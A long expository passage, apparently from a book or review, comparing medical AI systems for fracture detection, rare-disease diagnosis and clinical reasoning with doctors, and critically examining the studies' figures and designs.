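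Rarity was only one of the causes that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. The hip network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, including all but one of the 228 that were severely displaced, but it detected 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in one less common part of the bone. In a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, metal implants were uncommon (11%) but easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98. Joint degeneration was much more common (43%), but the AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of such images as abnormal.

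A doctor can look for these subgroups by listing the important subtypes in advance and labeling the test images, but may leave out one that matters. Looking through the errors can reveal a group that nobody thought of, as it did with the abnormal hips, though a very rare group may not produce enough errors to notice. Software can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked quite well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the collapsed lungs in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. It did not separate the subgroups on the limb X-rays. The problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which systems fail do not always match the patient details that developers have.

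### The worst mistake and the total number

Liu and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers routinely audit medical AI systems, looking for the worst mistake a system could make instead of its best performance. The auditors first list what could go wrong and rank each failure by how severe and frequent it would be. They then inspect the known errors, test subgroups and, if possible, alter images to provoke new errors. Depending on what they find, they might retrain the system, change its threshold, keep it away from certain patients or withdraw it. For the hip network, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding deformed hips if further monitoring confirms the problem.

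The network missed nine fractures and the best radiologist missed 11, so a hospital that rejected the network because of one embarrassing error might leave more patients undiagnosed. This is the argument for formulas over experts again, and it is a good one if every miss does the same harm. The network's misses were probably more harmful, because a patient it cleared might have gone home, while some of the doctors' misses were requests for another scan, which would often have found the fracture.

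How much the worst error matters also depends on who else looks at the image. A doctor would probably notice a badly displaced fracture at a glance, so missing one is dangerous mainly if the network works alone. According to Liu and colleagues, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. Software does not make those two mistakes. If people and software fail on different cases, using both could be safer than using whichever makes fewer errors. Passing only the six abnormal hips to a doctor who read them correctly would have cut the network's errors from ten to seven.

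### Fracture detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to test commercial fracture detectors on unusual subgroups, and old fractures are a recurring weakness. In a study of 2,783 patients at seven Danish hospitals, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, Bruun, Müller and their colleagues found that a commercial detector had a specificity of 88% overall but 57% in patients with old fractures. Another Danish study, *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026), covered 642 patients with hip or pelvic injuries. Specificity was 86% overall but 29% in patients with old fractures, though the confidence interval of 13% to 51% implies that this subgroup had only about two dozen patients. A doctor can ask when the pain started or look at an earlier X-ray, but software that receives only today's image may lack the information it needs to tell an old fracture from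 a new one.

Some results also vary by body part and hospital. Bruun and Müller found poor sensitivity for small, irregular bones in the wrist and foot, but some of their figures come from very few fractures. The 0% sensitivity for one foot bone has a confidence interval reaching 60%, which is consistent with missing all of only four fractures. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports that a detector called RBfracture had an overall sensitivity between 80% and 86% at every site, but its sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the others. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports that three products tested on 1,037 adults all did worse on patients with several fractures, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

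Most errors in everyday use may have little to do with rare conditions. *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of RBfracture on 2,054 examinations at Kettering General Hospital in England. RBfracture missed 54 of 563 fractures, and 50 of the 54 were subtle or barely displaced. Of its 58 false alarms, 53 came from worn joints, children's growth plates or artificial joints. These are common in emergency departments, so developers should be able to find more examples to train on.

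Training on difficult cases can work very well. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes OccuNet, a system that Chinese researchers tested in 2026 on 189 hip fractures confirmed by CT or MRI but unclear or invisible on the first X-ray. OccuNet found 94.7% of them from the X-rays, compared with 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency doctors. In the Adelaide test, subtle fractures were the only type on which the radiologists had the higher AUC, based on nine cases.

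Radiologists did better than software on a truly rare condition. Osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, affects about one person in 10,000, and repeated breaks and healing leave the bones looking unusual. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial detector on 48 children with the disease. Its makers had not specifically trained it for the condition. The detector was correct on 74.8% of 107 examinations, while seven radiologists with a special interest in pediatrics averaged 83.4%. The software missed 80 of 206 fractures, and the average radiologist missed 41.

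Pauling and colleagues also counted the cases in which at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of these 86 cases (88%). Meehl wanted this sort of count for experts who claim to have found an exception, and these radiologists did well on it. But a majority of seven is more reliable than one doctor on a night shift, and two other radiologists, who may make the same mistakes, decided which answers were correct.

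Still, when the radiologists reread the images with the software's results, their accuracy rose to 90.7%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average number of fractures they missed also rose, from 41 to 47, so they dropped some correct findings after seeing its results. No comparison group read the images twice without the software, so practice may explain part of the gain. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026), seven of eight junior doctors found more fractures with the software's help. The software alone raised false alarms on 27% of unbroken hips, but the doctors using it did so on only 9%, so they must have rejected many of its mistakes.

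Unlike the breast-screening trials, none of these studies randomly assigned patients to care with or without the software. In January 2025 NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, allowed hospitals to use four detectors for two years while their makers collect more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) considers the risk low because a health professional makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or specialist radiographer usually checks the X-ray later. It warns that there is little evidence for people with conditions that affect bone, including Paget's disease and osteogenesis imperfecta, and that the software could falsely reassure them. It also suggests that staff read each X-ray before looking at the software's answer.

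## Rare diseases: language models, older software and doctors compared

The children with brittle bone disease in the fracture study already had a diagnosis, but many people with a rare disease do not. According to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, patients wait 6.2 years on average for a confirmed diagnosis, and nearly half of them make more than five visits. These delays count against the view that people recognise the rare conditions that trained systems miss.

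Part of the explanation is that a doctor may never see a particular rare disease. A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, and *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people who have one at 3.5% to 5.9%. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would have 70 to 118 with some rare disease. But a particular disease that affects 1 person in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing among those 2,000. A doctor who meets 20,000 people in a career has about an 18% chance of ever seeing it.

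Specialists see far more of these patients. The first of the two teams traced 113 people whom two Beijing hospitals eventually diagnosed. On average, patients first visited the hospital 40 months after their symptoms began, and a doctor there suspected the right disease just under six months later. Nearly all the patients had already consulted doctors elsewhere, so the specialists could presumably build on earlier tests. Even so, any comparison between software and doctors depends heavily on which doctors take part.

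### How DeepRare works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, in which a language model directs other software to look for a diagnosis. *Nature* published the paper in February 2026. The system works in five steps:

1. A language model picks out the patient's signs and symptoms from the doctor's notes. DeepRare matches each one to the closest entry in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities, and drops any that has no close match.
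2. DeepRare searches the web, the medical literature and catalogues of rare diseases. It also looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. A smaller language model summarises the results and discards irrelevant ones.
3. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model each suggest possible diseases. If the patient has had a genetic test, a program called Exomiser ranks the genetic variants.
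4. The central language model reads all this material and drafts a list of diagnoses.
5. DeepRare looks up each disease on the list, and the central model removes those that do not fit. If none is left, DeepRare gathers more material and starts again. Otherwise it returns a ranked list with its reasons and links to the sources.

The search greatly improves accuracy. Across seven public sets of cases, the language model DeepSeek-V3 ranked the right disease first 27% of the time by itself and 57% of the time as the central model in DeepRare.

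### Five specialists and 163 patients

To compare DeepRare with doctors, Zhao and colleagues took 200 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and left out 37 that physicians considered too poorly described to diagnose. Five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, worked on the other 163. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the doctors. When up to five suggestions counted, the figures were 78.5% and 65.6%. The first suggestion is the fairer comparison, because the doctors could list fewer than five if they felt confident.

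DeepRare and the specialists saw only the coded symptoms, and patients in the hospital's full test set had an average of just four codes each. In the clinic, a specialist would also know the order in which the symptoms appeared and could examine the patient and ask questions. Chen and colleagues built a language model called RaDaR to read full medical notes. When they gave it only the codes, the share of cases in which the right disease was among its first five suggestions fell from 67% to 35% at one hospital and from 73% to 29% at another, which gives some idea of how much information the coding removes. DeepRare's result therefore shows that it can infer more than specialists from a few codes, but not that it would do better than specialists who have the patient in front of them.

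DeepRare's case bank also included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. On 153 Xinhua cases with diseases not in the bank, its first suggestion was right 37% of the time, compared with 58% on the hospital's full test set. The language model alone was right on 26% of those 153 cases. No doctors attempted these edge cases among rare diseases, so doctors' accuracy on them can't be compared with DeepRare's.

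Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's first five suggestions. In 82 of them, DeepRare had weighed the evidence badly. For example, it sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to only a few conditions. This is an unexpected form of the broken-leg problem, because the decisive fact was in the record but the system underrated it. In another 77 cases, it confused diseases that symptoms alone cannot distinguish. Only ten errors came from a false medical fact or a misused source.

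A genetic test can often separate such lookalikes. When the researchers added genetic data for 168 Xinhua patients, the share of correct first suggestions rose from 39.9% to 69.1%. Exomiser alone reached 55.9% with the same data.

### Exomiser and 5,213 case reports

Exomiser can also work from symptoms alone, and it uses no language model. Experts have listed the known signs of each catalogued disease in the standard vocabulary, and Exomiser compares the patient's codes with every list. The vocabulary is arranged like a family tree, so "focal seizure" and "generalised seizure" both come under "seizure". If the patient has one and the disease's list has the other, the disease gets partial credit for the heading they share. The credit is larger if few diseases come under that heading. In simplified form,

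$$\text{credit}=-\log_2(\text{share of diseases that have the sign})$$

If one disease in eight caused seizures, the shared heading would earn 3 points. An exact match on a sign found in one disease in 1,024 would earn 10. Exomiser finds the best match for each sign, combines the credits and ranks the diseases. (The full score also considers how many headings two signs have in common.)

This score does not depend on how many patients have the disease. Exomiser scores a condition known from three families the same way as one that affects thousands, whereas a data-trained system would lose the rarer condition in an average. However, Exomiser can suggest only catalogued diseases, and someone has to code the patient's signs correctly.

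Reese, Chimirri and colleagues compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published case reports covering 378 genetic diseases, without giving Exomiser or the models any genetic data. Their 2025 study, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, appeared in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* in 2026.

| | Right disease first | In first three | In first ten |
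|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| Best language model (OpenAI's o1-preview) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

The test suited Exomiser in some ways. The research team included people from the group that develops it, and the language models received the same codes in template sentences, without the narrative a doctor would write. The catalogue's disease lists also draw on published reports, so some of these patients' cases may have contributed to the lists that Exomiser matched them against.

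The language models are also old, since o1-preview dates from September 2024. In 2026 Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on the same reports. It included the right disease in its first five suggestions 48.2% of the time, better than Exomiser under their scoring rules. But they had trained RaDaR on tens of thousands of published case reports, possibly including some of those in the test. Exomiser has probably lost its lead over language models, though it is not clear that the language models are now much better.

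That benchmark did not include doctors, but 50 doctors were compared with a similar program, PhenoBrain, on patients from five hospital departments. According to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, PhenoBrain's first suggestion was right 49% of the time. The doctors averaged 41% alone and 45% when they could consult other sources, and ChatGPT scored 24%. The results differed greatly between departments. In cardiology, the doctors were right 53% of the time and PhenoBrain 20%, although each department contributed only about 15 patients.

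### Cases that specialists had not solved

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reported on 376 cases, mostly of children, that earlier genetic analysis had left unsolved. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method. For each case, the researchers gave the language model o3 Deep Research the patient's coded symptoms and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually for the child and both parents. They asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate, and a finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it.

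The work led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Somebody elsewhere had already made seven of them, but the team's records did not include them. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. Of 100 children with neurodevelopmental problems, 10 got a diagnosis, compared with only 2 of 200 cases of sudden unexpected death, probably because fewer of those deaths have a single genetic cause.

One of the 18 was a woman named Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. She was using a wheelchair and a ventilator by 13, and learned shortly before turning 28 that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a patient charity that counted only 60 published cases of the disease.

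In another case, a child with early psychosis was missing a piece of chromosome 22, but the table of variants did not list deletions of that size. The model still suggested the deletion, based on a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome and the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed it.

These results are impressive, but the researchers chose the cases because people had failed to solve them, so the study could not show whether the model misses cases that people solve. In their preliminary tests on solved cases, the model did not reliably find the answers that people had found. It was correct in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, but for only 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease.

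The study also had no comparison group. Genetic knowledge had advanced since many of the original analyses, so experts re-examining the cases without the model might have solved some of them too. The researchers did not measure how much time they spent on false leads. If they checked one lead per case, they did about 21 reviews for each diagnosis and 34 for each new one. That seems a reasonable amount of work to help families who have waited years, particularly as the model needed only six to ten minutes per case.

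### Doctors with a language model's help

Most patients first see a doctor who is not a specialist in rare diseases. Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether RaDaR could help such doctors. Eighty-four physicians from 28 hospitals in China and elsewhere took part, and 76 finished.

The physicians worked in neurology, internal medicine and pediatrics, with a median of four years' experience, and each diagnosed five cases from their own field. Unaided, one group was right 11.5% of the time and the other 13.3%. The first group reached 28.0% with internet search, and the second reached 49.4% with internet search and RaDaR, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). The two groups took about the same time per case.

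The physicians also rated their confidence. They had high or very high confidence in 27.1% of the wrong diagnoses in the search group and 65.9% in the RaDaR group. The search group gave 144 wrong answers out of 200, about 39 of them confident, and the RaDaR group gave 91 out of 180, about 60 of them confident. Confident errors therefore made up about 20% of all answers in the search group and 33% in the RaDaR group, even though the RaDaR group was more accurate overall. A doctor who is wrong but unsure will probably order another test or refer the patient, so the additional confident errors might offset some of the gain in accuracy in practice.

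Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of their 113 hospital patients, using what the doctors knew at each visit. In 61% of cases, its list of up to ten diseases included the final diagnosis before any doctor had recorded a suspicion of it. One patient had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested the right group of disorders at the first visit, and the doctors considered it at the fourth. A tissue sample later confirmed the diagnosis. Blood tests often miss these disorders because only some of the body's cells carry the mutation.

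RaDaR's average lead was 1.9 months, which is small beside the 40 months patients had taken to reach the hospital. RaDaR might save more time if family doctors used it earlier, but they would have less information to give it. Listing a disease among ten possibilities is also a much weaker claim than a doctor's recorded suspicion of it.

Doctors who see a language model's suggestions can still be less accurate than the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic doctors written descriptions of 40 rare diseases. Three of the four language models they tested identified 36 of the 40, or 90%. Intermediate doctors were right 42% of the time and senior doctors 59%. After seeing suggestions from one of the leading models, they improved to 69% and 83%. Both groups would have reached 90% by copying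 the model's first suggestion every time, so overriding it made them less accurate overall, as Grove and Meehl would have predicted.

### Hard cases, one question at a time

In all these tests, somebody else had already gathered the facts, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to request them. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of experts who decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. A separate program called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers from the case file. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, reports that some test results come from the file and others are synthetic, and that neither the system nor the doctors can tell which are which.

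*Science* published the study in October 2026. The Korean news report *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) gives the main figures. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors diagnosed 22% correctly without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency departments, the figures were 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for doctors.

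The improvement from 22% to 36% suggests that the doctors lacked knowledge as well as reasoning. They were internists and general practitioners, and Park reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. Comparing a simulated panel with a single generalist gives little evidence of how it would compare with a real panel. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has begun working with a Boston hospital to study the system there.

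### Published cases and tidy cases

Many of these tests use published cases, so the answers may have been in the language models' training text, but memorisation cannot explain all the results. The 5,213 case reports were all published, and the best language model still put the right disease first less than a quarter of the time. RaDaR did well on private hospital records, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and the unsolved genetic cases had no published answers to memorise. Microsoft's researchers also ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it, which rules out memorisation for that case only.

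Looking up a similar patient can work much like remembering the answer. On 40 published cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the right disease first 2.5% of the time on its own and 62.5% of the time with DeepRare's case bank. Zhao and colleagues had removed exact duplicates from the bank, but very similar cases remained. Good doctors also look up precedents, so the method is legitimate, but it will help much less when a patient has no close match.

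Published and standardised cases are also tidier than real ones. Li and colleagues built each of their 40 descriptions from the typical symptoms of one disease. Reese and colleagues mention an earlier study of 63 "textbook-like" descriptions, in which language models included the right disease in their first ten suggestions 81–89% of the time. On the 5,213 reports of actual patients, the best model did so 36.8% of the time. The studies used different models and scoring, but the gap is large enough to suggest that language models recognise typical forms of rare diseases much better than unusual ones.

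A written case also contains the results of tests that someone thought to order. *RareLens* describes a system that combines the answers of several language models. Its first suggestion was right for 65.5% of patients with rare diseases when it had only what a doctor would know at a first visit, and for 88.4% when it also had later laboratory and scan results. A patient gets those results only if a doctor suspects something unusual, and most of the evidence so far concerns patients whose doctors already had that suspicion.

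### A suggestion in a general clinic

A test in which every patient has a rare disease cannot measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not be penalized for it, while a doctor who usually considers common illnesses first, which is sensible in a general clinic, would do badly.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 1,227 rare-disease cases and 4,825 cases of people who were healthy or had a common condition. They told the model that it was a specialist in rare diseases and asked whether each case was more likely to be rare or common. It identified 91% of the rare cases, but only 27% of the cases it labelled rare were correct. This implies about 3,000 false alarms, covering 63% of the people without a rare disease. The prompt may have made false alarms more likely. A separate classifier that the researchers trained for this task identified 86%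 of the rare cases and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the others.

The system in *RareLens* also screens patients at a first visit. It had a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.5%, and 82% of its alarms were correct. But about 27% of the cases in its dataset were rare diseases, a far higher share than a family doctor would see. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at different rates of rare disease. The two lower rates are invented, and the lowest is meant to represent a general clinic where 1 patient in 200 has an undiagnosed rare disease.

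| Patients with an undiagnosed rare disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2% (as in the dataset) | 2,116 | 473 | 82% |
| 5% | 389 | 618 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 39 | 647 | 6% |

In the general clinic, the doctor would have to follow up about 18 alarms to find one patient with a rare disease, and the alarm would not identify the disease. If the system then named a disease for each of the 686 flagged patients, and its first answer was correct for 65.5% of those who really had a rare disease, about 25 of the names would be correct, or 1 in 27. DeepSeek-V3, which has a much higher rate of false alarms, would flag nearly 6,300 of the 10,000 patients to find 46.

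These figures assume that the system would be equally specific in a general clinic. It might not be, because its common cases came from hospital records and published reports, not from people with coughs and sore backs. Whether 18 follow-ups are too many depends on what they involve. A few extra questions or a cheap blood test would be easy to justify against a six-year wait. Sequencing 18 genomes would be harder, and some of the 17 people without a rare disease would spend months worrying that they had one.

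The doctor could also wait to use the system until a patient has made several visits without an explanation for their symptoms. Rare diseases should be more common in that group, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct. Patients with a rare disease would lose some time, but far less than most of them lose now.

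## Familiar medical questions with one detail changed

An edge case can also look ordinary. A patient has the usual symptoms of a common illness, but one unusual detail makes the usual answer wrong, as the hip cast does for Meehl's professor. The difficulty is noticing that the detail matters, so knowing about rare diseases doesn't help. Language models from 2024 were clearly worse at this than doctors. By January 2026 the best models had caught up with doctors on one set of test questions but still failed often on another.

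### The Einstellung effect

In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, a familiar method stops someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins described it in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several similar puzzles, people get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure 20. The old method still works, but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Many people don't notice the easier method, and some then get stuck on a puzzle that can't be solved any other way.

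Language models may pick up a similar habit from their training, which begins with predicting the next word of a text. If nearly all passages about drowsy patients on blood thinners describe doctors checking for bleeding in the brain, learning the rare exception barely improves a model's average accuracy, because rare cases have little effect on an average.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) offers this kind of explanation for the mistakes it reports, but does not test the cause directly. Newer models also start with next-word prediction and do much better on the same questions, so such training does not make the habit unavoidable.

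### The mARC-QA questions

Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Some combine a familiar warning sign with a fact that rules out the usual response. Others give a test result just past the normal cut-off for treatment, but for a patient to whom that cut-off does not apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information. The team kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

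Kim and colleagues give the example of a lethargic 40-year-old with the invented "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain, eyes or limbs. The patient is on life support and takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. A recording of brain waves lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The answer options are to scan for bleeding in the brain, scan for a stroke, repeat the recording, reverse the warfarin with plasma and vitamin K, or obtain more history.

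Lethargy in someone taking warfarin normally suggests bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain, which rules out that cause and explains the missing rhythm. It is unclear from the question whether the lethargy is new, so the right answer is to obtain more history. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was to reverse the warfarin because of possible bleeding inside the skull.

Kim and colleagues accept that questions like this one are unlikely to come up in practice. Another of their questions is closer to common sense. A man who has always lived on a space station appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and low blood pressure. GPT-4o recommended norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer was to try waking him.

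Five doctors averaged 66% on the 100 questions (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%). The best models, all released by early 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% each, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. The doctors did significantly better than every model, although they had only two hours, or 72 seconds per question.

Kim and colleagues put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. They measured confidence by how often the answers agreed, not by asking the model how confident it was. A model that gave the same wrong answer all 15 times therefore counted as fully confident. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were more so.

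Asking a model for its confidence may be even less useful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

### Newer models on altered cases

Several of the same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, the highest of any model. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the doctors' 66%. The gap on mARC-QA has therefore closed, but the comparison still relies on the original five doctors, and the questions had been online since early 2025, so some of the newer models may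 have been trained on them.

These models still do worse on the altered questions than on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 96.1% of 793 Japanese medical exam questions correctly, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*.

Models of the same generation did badly on a larger test. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 common conditions. The second case in each pair repeats the first, except that the key evidence points to a different disease. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time and found the new one only 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time.

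These failure rates may overstate the problem. The researchers chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and most details in each altered case still fit the original disease. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, so few were plainly faulty. But the study compared the models only with one another, not with doctors, who might also have missed many of the changes.

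### Doctors miss the detail too

The mARC-QA results partly support the reply that doctors also fixate. The five doctors got about a third of the questions wrong, although none should have required more than basic medical knowledge. On 20 questions, at least three of the doctors were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these, and Shidara and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11. They conclude that strong models can avoid fixation where people are most prone to it.

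That conclusion goes too far, because chance alone would produce about 20 such questions. Suppose that every question was equally hard and each doctor had a 34% chance of getting it wrong, regardless of the others. The probability that at least three of the five would be wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.34^{k}\,0.66^{5-k}\approx 0.22$$

This predicts 22 questions out of 100, on which the doctors would average 35%. They averaged 36% on the 20 questions. Their mistakes therefore look scattered, as they might be if the doctors were rushing, rather than concentrated on a few especially misleading questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions, almost the same as on all 100.

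Individual doctors may still have fixated, each on different questions. Kim and colleagues looked at the nine questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right and most doctors got wrong. The model seemed to follow the facts in the questions, while most doctors did not.

### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can also leave the patient unchanged and alter only the list of answers. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, they replaced "Reassurance", so a model had to reject every treatment on the list. After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained.

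All six models, tested in March and April 2025, did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93% to 84%, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 81% to 43%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

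Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions. But exam questions usually ask for the best of the options, so a model may have learned to choose the least bad one even when none is good, which would be a habit of test-taking more than of medicine. No doctors took the test, so it is also unclear how much the change would have affected them.

### Naming the disease and listing the possibilities

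Fixation should do the most harm early in a diagnosis, when a doctor needs to keep several explanations in mind. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual, revealing each case in stages. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, did best at naming the final diagnosis. They did worst at listing possible diagnoses, with failure rates often above 80%.

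A list counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time would therefore fail 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). With partial credit, the gap between listing possibilities and naming the final diagnosis was about 21 percentage points. That is still large, but the researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors.

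Rao and colleagues also propose an overall score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question along five evenly spaced axes, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order are *a*₁ to *a*₅, this gives

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model that gets 90% on all five kinds of question scores 0.81. A model that gets 100% on four kinds and 50% on the fifth has the same average accuracy and scores 0.80, so a serious weakness lowers the score by only 0.01. The models' scores range from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than their accuracies, which range from 0.81 to 0.90, but squaring the accuracies would spread them out about as much. The results for each stage are more informative than the score.

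### ChatGPT Health and the asthma patient

Errors on unusual details matter most when a patient acts on the advice alone. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month, when it ran on GPT-5-mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions, made 16 versions of each, and asked it how urgently the patient needed care.

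Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer. For these, ChatGPT Health was right in 35% of the mildest cases, 93% of those needing a doctor within weeks, 77% of those needing one within 24 to 48 hours, and 48% of emergencies. Errors were most common at the two extremes, but they are less alarming than these figures suggest. For the mildest cases, it mostly advised seeing a doctor within weeks and never recommended an emergency department.

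The emergencies were of only two kinds, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In a separate test of strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. The asthma errors still illustrate fixation well. In one answer, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could speak in full sentences.

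An irrelevant detail could also change ChatGPT Health's response. It displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of a case in which a patient described suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which did not make the patient any safer, the helpline disappeared from all 16.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered twice in each format. The table shows how many responses, out of 12, sent the patient to an emergency department.

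| Emergency | Original exam-style question | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 to 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 to 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

(The ranges reflect disagreements between the two language models that graded the free answers.)

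In the original format, the newer models got three of the four emergencies right every time. They missed only the asthma patient without test results, and a physician on the team doubted that this patient needed to go to an emergency department. The free answers scored much worse, but all those counted as misses advised care within a day or two, usually the same day, and many also told the patient when to go straight to an emergency department.

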